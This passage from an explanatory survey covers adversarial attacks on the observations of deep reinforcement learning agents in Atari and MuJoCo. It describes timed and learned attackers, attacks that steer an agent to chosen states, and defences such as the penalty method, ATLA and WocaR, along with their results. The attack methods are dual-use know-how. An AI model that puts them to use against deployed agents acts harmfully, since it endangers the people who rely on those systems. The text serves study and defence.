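Kos and Song also tested how often the attacker has to alter the screen. When they altered only every tenth frame, at ε = 0.001, the attack was not very effective. A single wrong move does little harm in Pong if the agent has nine unaltered frames in which to correct it. An attacker who picks the right frames does much better. But when they computed a new change every tenth frame and added the same change to the frames in between, the attack worked as well as one computed afresh for every frame. A change computed for one screen can therefore work on the screens that follow, at least when they are nearly the same, and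 the attacker can spend ten times as long on each calculation.

Kos and Song's last experiment tested retraining as a defence. They kept training the agent while adding either random noise or fast-gradient changes to every frame. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it. With enough noise or large enough changes during retraining, the agent withstood fast-gradient attacks, including some larger or smaller than those it had met. Retraining on attacked frames seemed to work better than retraining on noise, though they called these results preliminary.

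Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with noise did not help their digit classifiers, but their noise was the same size as the attack. Kos and Song trained with noise of size β = 0.05 and 0.1, then attacked with perturbations of size ε between 0.001 and 0.01, so their noise was 5 to 100 times as large as the attack.

Kos and Song also found signs that the defence was limited. They altered a single frame by varying amounts, both in the direction of the attack and in a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped which action the network chose. The map was a patchwork in which small changes led to different actions, even after they merged the six joystick actions into the three that have different effects in Pong (up, down and no movement). Retraining did not make the patches larger or smoother, and seemed to break them up further. The agent had learned to cope with the fast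 gradient sign method, but other small changes to the frame could still alter its action. Kos and Song warned that slower attacks, which search for the best change over many steps, might still succeed. Image classifiers trained on single-step attacks had already failed against such attacks.

### Writing directly to the input

In both studies the attacker could overwrite the numbers that reach the network, which is a strong assumption. The attacks with the smallest changes depend on it completely, because rounding to 8 bits would erase those changes. An intruder with that much access could more easily replace the whole screen or send a different command to the game. The result at 0.001 is better read as a measurement of how close ordinary screens are to screens on which the policy fails.

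The stack of four screens also helps the attacker. Each screen is part of the network's input for four successive decisions, and the attack computes a change to the whole stack each time, so it can alter the same screen in four different ways. Someone who tampers with a camera or the scene in front of it can alter each picture only once.

Later studies have mostly kept the assumption. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has the true state of the world at every moment, a clean copy of the environment, the victim's policy and full knowledge of its defences. They describe this as the worst case. It is useful for testing whether a defence holds, but of little use for estimating how likely an attack is.

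Huang and colleagues suggested that an attacker without access to the software could put paint on a road to make a self-driving car lose its lane. The printed photographs of Kurakin and colleagues make this more plausible, but neither of the 2017 studies tested an attack of this kind.

### The same attack in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary deep Q-networks are no safer now than they were in 2017. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked them with projected gradient descent, the many-step version of the fast gradient sign method. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. In Pong, the average score fell from 21 to −21, the best and worst possible results. It fell from 33.9 to 0 in Freeway, from 1,325.5 to 27 in BankHeist and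 from 43,795 to 0 in RoadRunner. Networks that Li and colleagues had trained to resist such attacks kept nearly all their scores.

In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the single-step method to compare attacks computed on the victim with attacks computed on a substitute policy. The table gives the average scores of their DQN policies over ten runs.

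| Game | No attack | Computed on the victim | Computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | 18.4 |
| Breakout | 355.8 | 34.3 | 118.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,555.8 | 401.3 | 2,015.5 |

When the attacker had the victim's weights, the attack was as effective as in 2017. Policies trained with A3C, TRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization) did about as badly as DQN. In Breakout, for example, all four kept between 8 and 10% of their normal score. He and colleagues allowed changes larger than 0.001 per pixel, and noise is visible in their pictures of the attacked screens. DQN may therefore be especially fragile only when the changes are very small.

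Transfer was much less reliable. The substitute attack removed about two thirds of the score in Breakout and more than 40% in Chopper Command, but almost nothing in Pong. One likely reason is that He and colleagues gave the substitutes a different network design as well as a different algorithm, while Huang and colleagues had kept the design the same. (For the single-step attack, their results for Qbert, Space Invaders and most of Seaquest show identical averages with and without access to the victim, which looks like a copying error, so those games cannot help to settle the question.)

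A policy can be vulnerable even if its weights stay secret. The DQN policy that scored well at Pong under the substitute attack fell to −18.3 under a stronger attack, which He and colleagues trained on data from substitute policies. They found a similar pattern for retraining, which supports Kos and Song's warning about their own retrained agents. Adversarially trained Pong policies still scored between 16 and 19 under the single-step method, but between −8 and −12 under the stronger attack.

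The damage is smaller and less regular when the input is not a picture. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested policies for landing a spacecraft, which receive 8 numbers, and for driving on a motorway, which receive 25. It averaged the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and compared it with the return without an attack. The single-step method reduced a DQN policy's return by 21% in the landing task but only 3% on the motorway. By the linear argument, attacks should be weaker on such small inputs, because a budget of 0.05 spread over 8 inputs can shift a linear unit by only 0.4m, compared with 28m for a budget of 0.001 spread over an Atari input. But the motorway policy has more inputs than the landing policy and suffered less, so the task matters too, and a lander can crash after a few badly timed bursts of its engines.

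In the landing task, the single-step attack also hurt the DQN policy more than the many-step attack, which lowered its return by 15%. A many-step attack is normally better at making the preferred action less probable, but a larger drop in that probability does not always produce a larger drop in return.

Sun and colleagues make a different criticism of this whole family of attacks. They argue that limiting the size of the change stops the attacker from altering what a picture means. In a driving simulator, an attack with a budget of 15/255 covered the view with obvious noise but did not remove the pedestrians from the crossing. Defences that clean up noise can undo such an attack. Sun and colleagues instead used an image-generating model to redraw the view without the pedestrians. Across several environments, attacks of this type cut the return by more than half, even against the best defences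 they tested. The fake ball in Pong had already worked in a similar way, by adding a plausible object to the scene.

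## From 2017: attacks planned over a whole episode

The first attacks on Atari-playing agents made the policy's preferred action less likely at every step, even when a wrong move would hardly reduce the agent's reward. In Pong, for instance, the agent can move its paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far side of the screen and still get back in time.

Q-values measure this cost exactly. Suppose a victim plays optimally, and an attacker makes it take action a once instead of the best action a*. The victim's expected return falls by Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a). If the attacker interferes throughout an episode, the total loss is

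E[ Σ γᵗ · (Q(sₜ, a*ₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where aₜ is the action the victim takes at step t, and the average runs over the states it reaches under attack. An attacker can therefore save the changes for steps where the gap between actions is wide. It can also pay to cause a small loss now if this brings the victim to a state where a later mistake costs much more.

For example, a robot at a fork can take a direct route worth 10 points, a detour worth 9, or a path along a cliff edge worth 9.5 if it walks carefully. An attacker who thinks only one step ahead sends the robot on the detour, where it loses 1 point. An attacker who plans further ahead sends it along the cliff, where it loses only half a point at first, and then makes it take one wrong step at the edge.

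### Choosing the moment

Kos and Song tested a simple form of timing in Pong. They altered a frame only when the critic's estimate V(s) exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This attack changed about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Their attack on every tenth frame changed a similar number, 125, but did much less damage.

A state can have a high value even when the agent's action doesn't matter, though. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, for example, V(s) is high, but the agent will score whatever it does.

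Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at the actions instead. Their strategically timed attack alters the screen only when

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s) ≥ β,

that is, when the probability of the victim's favourite action exceeds that of its least favourite by at least a threshold β. If a well-trained policy gives all actions similar probabilities, the choice probably makes little difference. If it strongly prefers one, a mistake is probably expensive. In one Pong game, c was small at step 25, with the ball far from the paddle, and altering that screen had no effect on the score. At step 84 the ball was close and c was above the threshold. The altered screen made the agent move down instead of up, and it missed the ball.

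When the rule selects a step, the attacker looks for a small change that makes the victim take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues computed this change with a many-step search that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016. They kept the change below 0.007 per pixel, just under two brightness levels out of 255, and tested policies trained with DQN and A3C on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

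The rule is a shortcut, because an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible attack schedules, more than 10³⁰ for 100 steps, which is too many to try. The rule also measures the victim's confidence rather than the points at stake. For a deep Q-network, Lin and colleagues computed c from the same softmax probabilities as Huang and colleagues. If two actions have Q-values of 0.80 and 0.78, c is 0.01. If every reward in the game were ten times as large, the Q-values would be 8.0 and 7.8 and c would be 0.10, although the situation is the same. An attacker therefore has to tune β for each game.

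### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also proposed the enchanting attack, which tries to lead the victim to a particular state a given number of steps later. The attacker first trains a network on video of the game to predict the screens that follow from any sequence of actions. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of actions, predict where each one leads, and keep the 400 whose final screen is closest to the target. Sample new sequences that resemble these, and repeat the selection several times.
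2. Take the best sequence as the plan.
3. Alter the current screen so that the victim takes the first action of the plan.
4. Observe the new screen and plan again from there, in case the victim did something else.

To choose targets without bias, the researchers saved the game at ten different points, took random actions from each and used the resulting state as the target. The attack counted as a success if the victim ended close enough to the target screen. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

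These figures show that an attacker can control a sequence of actions, but they don't measure harm, because the targets were arbitrary. Some targets may also have been easy to reach. Lin and colleagues did not report how often an agent came equally close without an attack.

### The strongest possible attacker

A rule of thumb for timing doesn't show how much worse an attack could get. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) made this question precise by defining the state-adversarial Markov decision process. This adds to an ordinary process, with rewards R and transition probabilities p, a set B(s) for each state s, containing the states that the attacker may show the victim in place of s. With a perturbation budget ε, B(s) contains everything within ε of the true observation. The attacker is a function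 ν that picks one member of B(s). The victim acts on ν(s), but the process continues from the true state s.

For a victim with a fixed policy π, the return under the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) · Σ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sums run over the actions a and the next states s′. For each permitted false state ŝ, the attacker works out what the victim would do on seeing it and where that would lead from the true state. The attacker then picks the ŝ with the lowest total of immediate reward and future value. The V(s′) on the right already assumes the best possible attack at every later step, so the equation accounts for the cliff as well as the fork. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the solution.

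An ordinary agent's Bellman equation has the same form, with a maximum in place of the minimum. From the attacker's side, showing a false state is an action. The victim's policy never changes, so it works like part of the environment. It converts the false state into a move, and the move produces the next state with probability

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σ π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a).

The attacker receives a reward of −r whenever the victim receives r. The attacker's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process whose best policy is the strongest attack, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for that policy. This holds only if the victim has stopped learning, because otherwise the same false state would have different effects at different times.

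Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an environment with three states and two actions. The best policy takes action 2 in state S₁ and action 1 in S₂ and S₃. The attacker shows the victim S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃.

| True state | State the victim sees | Action it takes | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | S₂ | 1 | 2 |
| S₂ | S₁ | 2 | 1 |
| S₃ | S₁ | 2 | 1 |

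The victim is wrong every time and earns nothing. A policy that picks actions at random doesn't depend on observations, so the attacker can't influence it. Suppose the best action in each state earns 1 point, the other action earns 0, and γ = 0.99. The best policy then has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 without an attack and 0 with one. The random policy is right half the time, so its expected return is 50 in both cases.

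In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues proved that this no longer holds under attack. There may be no best policy, because protecting the return from one state can mean lowering the return from another. They also derived a limit on the damage, which became the basis of a training method.

### Different actions and lower returns

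Zhang and colleagues then attacked policies trained with PPO to control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The bodies were the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and Humanoid, which has a full body with arms. The policies received numbers describing the body's state, rather than the images that Atari agents receive. The attacker could change each normalised number by up to 0.075, or 0.05 for Walker2d.

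In the maximal action difference attack, the attacker picks the false state that changes the victim's action probabilities the most. In the robust Sarsa attack, the attacker first observes the victim and trains a network to estimate its Q-values, the return that follows each action if the victim then follows its usual policy. The attacker then picks the false state that leads to the action with the lowest estimate. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

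| Task | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

In Walker2d, an attack that pushed actions as far as possible from normal reduced the victim's return by only 3%, no more than random noise did. An attack that chose actions by their consequences reduced it by 80%. In Humanoid, the two attacks did almost equal damage, so nearly any large change of action there seems to lead to a fall.

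Another attack used the critic from the victim's training to pick the false state with the lowest value, V. The victim still scored 4,589 on Walker2d, almost as much as without an attack. V estimates how well the victim would do if it were really in the false state, but the attacker needs to know what the victim's response to the false state will do in the true one.

Robust Sarsa also does not account for what the attacker could do later, because its Q-values are calculated as if the victim will see truthful observations from the next step on.

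### Training a network to attack

The same group removed this limit a year later in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They trained a second neural network as the attacker and rewarded it for reducing the victim's reward. At each step, this network reads the true state and outputs a change to the victim's observation, which the program trims to the allowed size. Training the network doesn't require the victim's weights or gradients, but it does require running the victim through many practice episodes and seeing the rewards.

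Planning made attacks more damaging on two other MuJoCo bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa brought them almost to a stop, and they earned less than a tenth of their normal return. The learned attacker made them move backwards, away from the goal, and they earned large negative returns. An attacker who wants a robot to go somewhere it shouldn't would need this control over its direction.

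Zhang and colleagues also tested a victim with no neural network. It crossed a small grid to a target worth 1 point, avoiding traps worth −1 point each, and it followed an exact table of the best move for every square. The attacker could shift the position the victim observed by one square. It learned when to do this, and made the victim walk into a trap again and again without reaching the target.

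From this, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two sources of weakness. A network may respond wrongly to an observation that has barely changed, as image classifiers do. A policy may also depend so heavily on accurate observations that an ordinary error in them makes it fail, even if the network processes them perfectly. The grid victim had only the second weakness. But an error of one square is large on a small grid and changes what the observation means. The tiny changes that defeat Atari agents leave the ball's position as clear as before, and Zhang and colleagues think those failures come mainly from the network.

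### Separating the plan from the pixels

A learned attacker has to output a change for every input value, which is practical for a simulated robot but very hard for Atari, where the input has 28,224 values. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the pixels matter only through their effect on the victim's action probabilities, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Showing the victim an altered state ŝ instead of the true state s has the same result as replacing its action probabilities π(·|s) with π(·|ŝ).

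Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, has two components. The "director" is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each step it proposes a direction in which to shift the victim's action probabilities, such as less "up" and more "down". The "actor", which is not trained, uses the victim's weights to calculate the change within the budget that shifts the probabilities furthest in that direction. Sun and colleagues proved that, in principle, this division does not weaken the attack. At least one of the strongest attacks on a victim always shifts the probabilities as far as possible in some direction, so a director that tries every direction can find it.

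This division also separates the two sources of weakness. The victim's network determines how far the actor can push the probabilities, and the game determines how much return the victim then loses. To be this efficient, the attacker needs the victim's weights, or a substitute network whose attacks happen to transfer to the victim.

Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD lowered returns more than earlier attacks in a range of Atari games and MuJoCo tasks, but a later comparison by another group is less favourable to PA-AD.

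### Learning from earlier attacks

In 2026, He and colleagues compared PA-AD and both 2017 timing methods with their own attack, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT). AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks. For each recorded change, it estimates the advantage, or how much more long-term damage the change did than was typical in the same situation. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then learns to produce changes with a high advantage, given the recent history of screens, actions and changes. It processes this history through three windows, the shortest covering five steps, to detect both short and long patterns.

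Estimates of the advantage A can be far too high for situations that are rare in the recordings. AAT therefore replaces A with A / (1 + λ|A|), which stays close to A when A is small and never exceeds 1/λ.

The table gives average scores over ten runs for policies trained with DQN. One Pong policy used adversarial training, and the other used the training method derived from the state-adversarial process.

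| Attack | Breakout, no defence | Pong, adversarial training | Pong, state-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Single-step method | 34.3 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Timed by value (Kos and Song) | 31.5 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Timed by preference (Lin and colleagues) | 57.7 | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | −4.7 | −1.4 |
| AAT | 6.6 | −10.2 | −8.2 |

PA-AD did less damage to the undefended Breakout policy than the single-step method, which doesn't plan. But only the attacks that take future reward into account turned the defended Pong policies' wins into losses. Planning adds little against an ordinary network because crude attacks can already bring it close to failure. When training has made the network more resistant to attack, the attacker can force fewer errors and has to choose them carefully.

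He and colleagues say PA-AD underperformed in Breakout because it computes each change without considering the previous ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since the single-step method also ignores them and scored better. In theory, if the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the true state, the strongest attack depends only on the current state, though history may still make a good attack easier to learn. A simpler possibility is that the director had too little training, which is a common risk when researchers rerun a rival method.

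AAT was not the strongest attack in every test. In Pong, PA-AD lowered the average score of A3C policies under state-adversarial training to −3.4, compared with −1.5 for AAT. AAT can recombine earlier successful attacks, but it depends heavily on having them in its recordings. In Seaquest, it cut a DQN policy's score from about 2,385 to 360 after learning from attacks that had removed more than 80% of the score, but only to 2,326 after learning from random attacks that had removed less than half.

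In a football simulation, the single-step and timed attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it. AAT, which takes future reward into account, tended to make the player pass to an opponent, giving the other team a better chance to score.

### Agents with a memory

All the theory so far assumes that the victim reacts only to what it sees now, but many newer agents also keep a memory. A world-model agent learns to predict how its surroundings will change and trains on those predictions. The widely used Dreamer agents compress each camera image and combine it with a running internal state, which an actor uses to choose actions and a critic uses to estimate V. A false image can therefore affect the current action and remain in the memory.

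Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents of this family on 20 simulated tasks, half of them with a robot arm and half with balancing, walking and similar movements. The attacker knew all the weights and used either the single-step method or ten steps of projected gradient descent, with one of five aims:

- change the action probabilities as much as possible;
- make the choice of action more random;
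- lower the critic's estimate of V;
- push the internal state away from its normal value;
- widen the gap between what the agent predicted and what the image seems to show.

The four agents and 20 tasks make 80 agent-task pairs. Attacks aimed at lowering the critic's estimate did the most damage in 32 of them, and attacks aimed at making actions more random did the most in 28. Attacks aimed at changing the action probabilities directly did the most damage in only 12, and the two aims specific to world models were the most damaging in 4 each.

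The success of the attack on V is surprising, since a similar attack had failed against Walker2d in 2020. The critic doesn't choose a Dreamer agent's actions during play, so a low estimate does no harm by itself. But the actor and the critic take the same internal state as input, so an image that sharply lowers the critic's estimate has probably distorted the actor's input too.

*ARB4WM* also varied the timing of the attacks. The table covers four of the movement tasks and the attack on the agent's predictions. Each figure is the share of the maximum score, averaged over the four agents and over budgets from 0 to 0.12. This average includes unattacked play (budget 0), so the figures understate the damage at the larger budgets.

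| Frames altered | Attack on predictions | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| First half of the episode | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Every 2nd | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Every 4th | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When the attacker altered every fourth frame, the agents did almost as well as under random noise. Three unaltered frames in a row seem to be enough to correct most of the damage. However, the altered frames were evenly spaced, and the benchmark did not test attacks at well-chosen moments, although timing had mattered a lot in Pong.

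Attacks in the first half of an episode did more harm than attacks on the same number of frames in the second half. *ARB4WM* attributes this to false information that stays in the agent's memory. Early attacks can also have lasting physical effects, since a walker that falls still has to get up after the attack stops. An agent without memory would face the same difficulty, but the benchmark did not include one for comparison. None of the five aims takes later attacks into account, so a learned attacker might do considerably more damage to these agents.

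### From simulators to real systems

All of these experiments took place in games or simulators. The papers mention self-driving cars and factory robots as reasons to study the problem, and present harm to such machines only as a possibility. Lin and colleagues, for example, suggest that an enchanting attack could make a car hit a chosen obstacle, but they tested the attack only on Atari games.

Planning makes some parts of a real attack easier. An attacker who needs to alter only a quarter of the frames is harder to detect, and a trained attacker can work quickly. According to He and colleagues, AAT takes about 1.6 milliseconds to compute a change in Pong, compared with 5.3 for the single-step method. But the attacker still has to alter the victim's input while the victim is running, and planning also requires many practice episodes with the victim, a good substitute for it, or a model that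 predicts how the victim's surroundings will change next.

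## From 2018: training policies to withstand altered inputs

Adversarial training had made image classifiers harder to fool, so researchers tried it on policies too. In 2017, Kos and Song had got somewhat encouraging results from retraining a Pong agent, but larger tests went badly.

### Adversarial training without labels

Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir trained deep Q-networks on several Atari games while attacking some of the frames, and found that the networks struggled to adapt. According to a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, this training raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to only −5, where +21 is perfect. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, attacking half of the frames, their network still scored −21 under ten steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10.1.

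Simulated robots did even worse. A PPO policy for the one-legged Hopper normally earned about 3,168 points. When the researchers attacked it during half of its training steps, the trained policy scored 174 points without attacks, and when they attacked it throughout training, it scored 6. In 2021, however, Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper against the same kind of attack without such a collapse. Their policy earned 2,755 points when left alone, but the strongest attack cut that to 291, less than half of what an ordinary policy scored under attack.

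Unlike a classifier, an agent under attack has no correct labels to learn from. It acts badly, earns little reward whatever it tries, and experiences mostly failure. A Hopper that falls at every attempt never reaches the states in which it could learn to hop. The attacks used in training were also weak because they followed the gradients of the agent's own critic, so a policy that had adapted to them could still fail against stronger attacks.

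### When no policy is best

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theoretical difficulty in 2020, using the three-state environment described earlier. Action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "move on" to the next state in a circle. Moving earns 1 point in S₁, staying earns 1 point in S₂ and S₃, and everything else earns nothing. The attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one. With γ = 0.99, the returns under the strongest attacker are as follows.

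| Policy | Starting in S₁ | Starting in S₂ | Starting in S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in some states, move in others (six policies) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, half and half | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If a deterministic policy stays in some states and moves in others, the attacker can trigger either action and so always make it take the wrong one. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move", and each does worse than the random policy from at least one starting state. The best defence may therefore have to be random.

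There may also be no policy that is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, as "always stay" does, so it could never move from either. If it had any chance of moving when shown S₁, the attacker could make it move by showing it S₁ while it was really in S₂ or S₃. It must therefore stay in S₁ too, where it earns nothing and the random policy earns 50.

This attacker is very powerful because it can disguise any state as any other. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds on the group's earlier work, which restricts the attacker to changes that leave the best action the same. A policy that is optimal under attack then exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy. This is because every permitted false state calls for the same action as the true state, so a policy that acts optimally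 on the state it observes always chooses the best action.

The disagreement is about which description fits real tasks. Changing a Pong screen by one brightness level doesn't move the ball, so the restriction is reasonable there. But when a car finds its position by satellite, a small error near a wall can change whether it turns or drives on. Li and colleagues think the restriction holds in most practical tasks, but it must fail wherever the budget is large enough to move an observation past a point where the best action changes.

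### A limit on the damage

Even without a best policy, a designer can limit how much a given policy loses. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if V is the normal value of a state and Ṽ its value under the strongest attacker,

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

with

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If an attack shifts the probabilities of two actions from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.59 and 0.41, D is 0.01. The random policy in the table does not depend on its input, so D is 0 and the theorem correctly implies that the policy loses nothing.

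For most other policies, the limit is too high to be informative. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, and α is about 19,800. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce them by more than 200 points. The limit is therefore informative only if D stays below 200/19,800, or about 0.01, in every state. A deep Q-network always takes the action it rates highest, so D is either 0 or 1. If no permitted change alters any action, the network loses nothing. Otherwise, the limit is about 19,800 points.

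The constant is large because in some tasks a single mistake can permanently reduce the rewards an agent earns. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step on a narrow path, but one wrong action sends it over an edge, after which it loses 1 point per step forever. If an attack raises the chance of the wrong action from 0 to 0.001 per step, the expected return falls from 100 to 81.8. This loss of 18.2 points is close to the theorem's limit of 19.8. Where an agent can recover from its mistakes, as in Pong, the same shift in probabilities reduces the return far less.

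### A penalty for changing the action

Zhang and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method by adding its right-hand side, in a softer form, to the ordinary training loss:

loss + κ · Σ over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

The sum runs over states that the agent has visited, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. For PPO, the researchers replaced D with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure that is easier to compute and also limits D. For a deep Q-network, with a* as its favourite action on the unaltered screen, the penalty for each state is

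max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

Once a* leads every other action by at least c on every permitted screen, the penalty is at its minimum, and training concentrates on other screens.

This resembles adversarial training of a classifier, with the agent's own choice as the label. Unlike in the failed attempts, the agent acts on true observations and training uses the altered ones only to compute the penalty, so the attacks do not ruin the experience the agent learns from.

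The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. One method searches for a bad ŝ by gradient steps. Another, convex relaxation, calculates limits on each layer's output for all permitted inputs at once, which gives a value that the true maximum can't exceed. The table shows results for deep Q-networks trained with convex relaxation and attacked with ten steps of projected gradient descent, at a budget of 1/255. The last column gives the share of actions that the relaxation proved would stay the same under any permitted change.

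| Game | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, attacked | Actions proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 | 9 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 | 14 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The RoadRunner results show why the penalty can help even where the theorem guarantees nothing. The relaxation failed to certify more than half of the actions, yet the attack did not lower the score, and extending it to 50 steps made no real difference. The theorem assumes the worst state and the most harmful mistake. The penalty makes mistakes rarer across all the states the agent visits, and most of them would have done little harm anyway.

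For simulated robots, the penalty reduced the damage from attacks but did not eliminate it. Under the strongest of five attacks, the Hopper policy earned 1,403 points instead of 734, and the Walker2d policy earned 2,468 instead of 914. The Humanoid policy earned 6,074 instead of 884, and its score without an attack also rose, from 5,271 to 6,624. Humanoid has 376 inputs and is hard to train, so the penalty may have helped it learn more stably.

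### Training against a learned attacker

The penalty treats all changes of action alike, although some reduce the return much more than others. It also can't fix a policy that relies on exact observations, such as one that follows a route along a cliff edge. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues set κ to 1 for Hopper, the return without an attack fell to 1,436, and the policy was still less robust than the best ones they trained another way.

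Their alternative, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses a second network as the attacker. It trains the attacker to lower the agent's reward while the agent is held fixed, then trains the agent against the fixed attacker, and repeats. The agent learns from the consequences of its mistakes over whole episodes, and can discover that a safer route earns more reward under attack.

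Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent a memory. Against a fixed attacker, the agent's environment is partially observed, so past observations help it work out the true state. On their small grid with traps, an approximate solver for such environments found a policy with memory that avoided almost all the damage. But memory is not a defence in itself, as an agent with memory but ordinary training earned −886 on HalfCheetah under attack, less than an agent without memory.

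The table gives average returns without an attack and under the strongest attack the researchers found after trying several types and training hundreds of attackers. For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported results for the one with median robustness.

| Task and budget | Ordinary PPO | Penalty | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
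| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The combination did best under attack in all four tasks. This fits the earlier distinction between weaknesses in the network and weaknesses in the plan. The penalty mattered most in Ant, which has 111 inputs, far more than the other three.

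### Estimating the worst case

Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which Yongyuan Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates the damage without an attacker. It uses convex relaxation to find the set A(s) of actions that some permitted change could induce in state s. An additional network then learns a worst-case Q-value from the target

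r + γ · min over a in A(s′) of Q(s′, a).

Using the minimum instead of the usual maximum models an attacker who picks the most harmful action they can cause at every later step. Training favours actions with high worst-case values and penalises changed actions more heavily in states where a mistake would do serious harm. The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the additional network can be wrong.

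Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested several of these methods with 2,328 trained attackers per agent, compared with between 30 and about 200 in earlier studies. They had noticed that the attacker settings most damaging to one defence were usually not the most damaging to another, so a defence can look strong only because nobody has found the right settings. Averages over many attackers are also misleading. In one comparison, the agent with the best average failed catastrophically against a few attackers.

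The table shows returns without an attack and against the most damaging attacker, with the same budgets as before.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| ATLA without memory | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

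The researchers' own method, Advis, estimates the worst case from episodes that the agent has already played. If an attacker could lower the probability of a recorded action from 0.5 to 0.4, that step gets a weight of 0.8. The product of the weights along an episode determines how much the episode counts in an estimate of the return under attack. Advis needs no additional network or play, but its returns without an attack were lower than those of most rivals.

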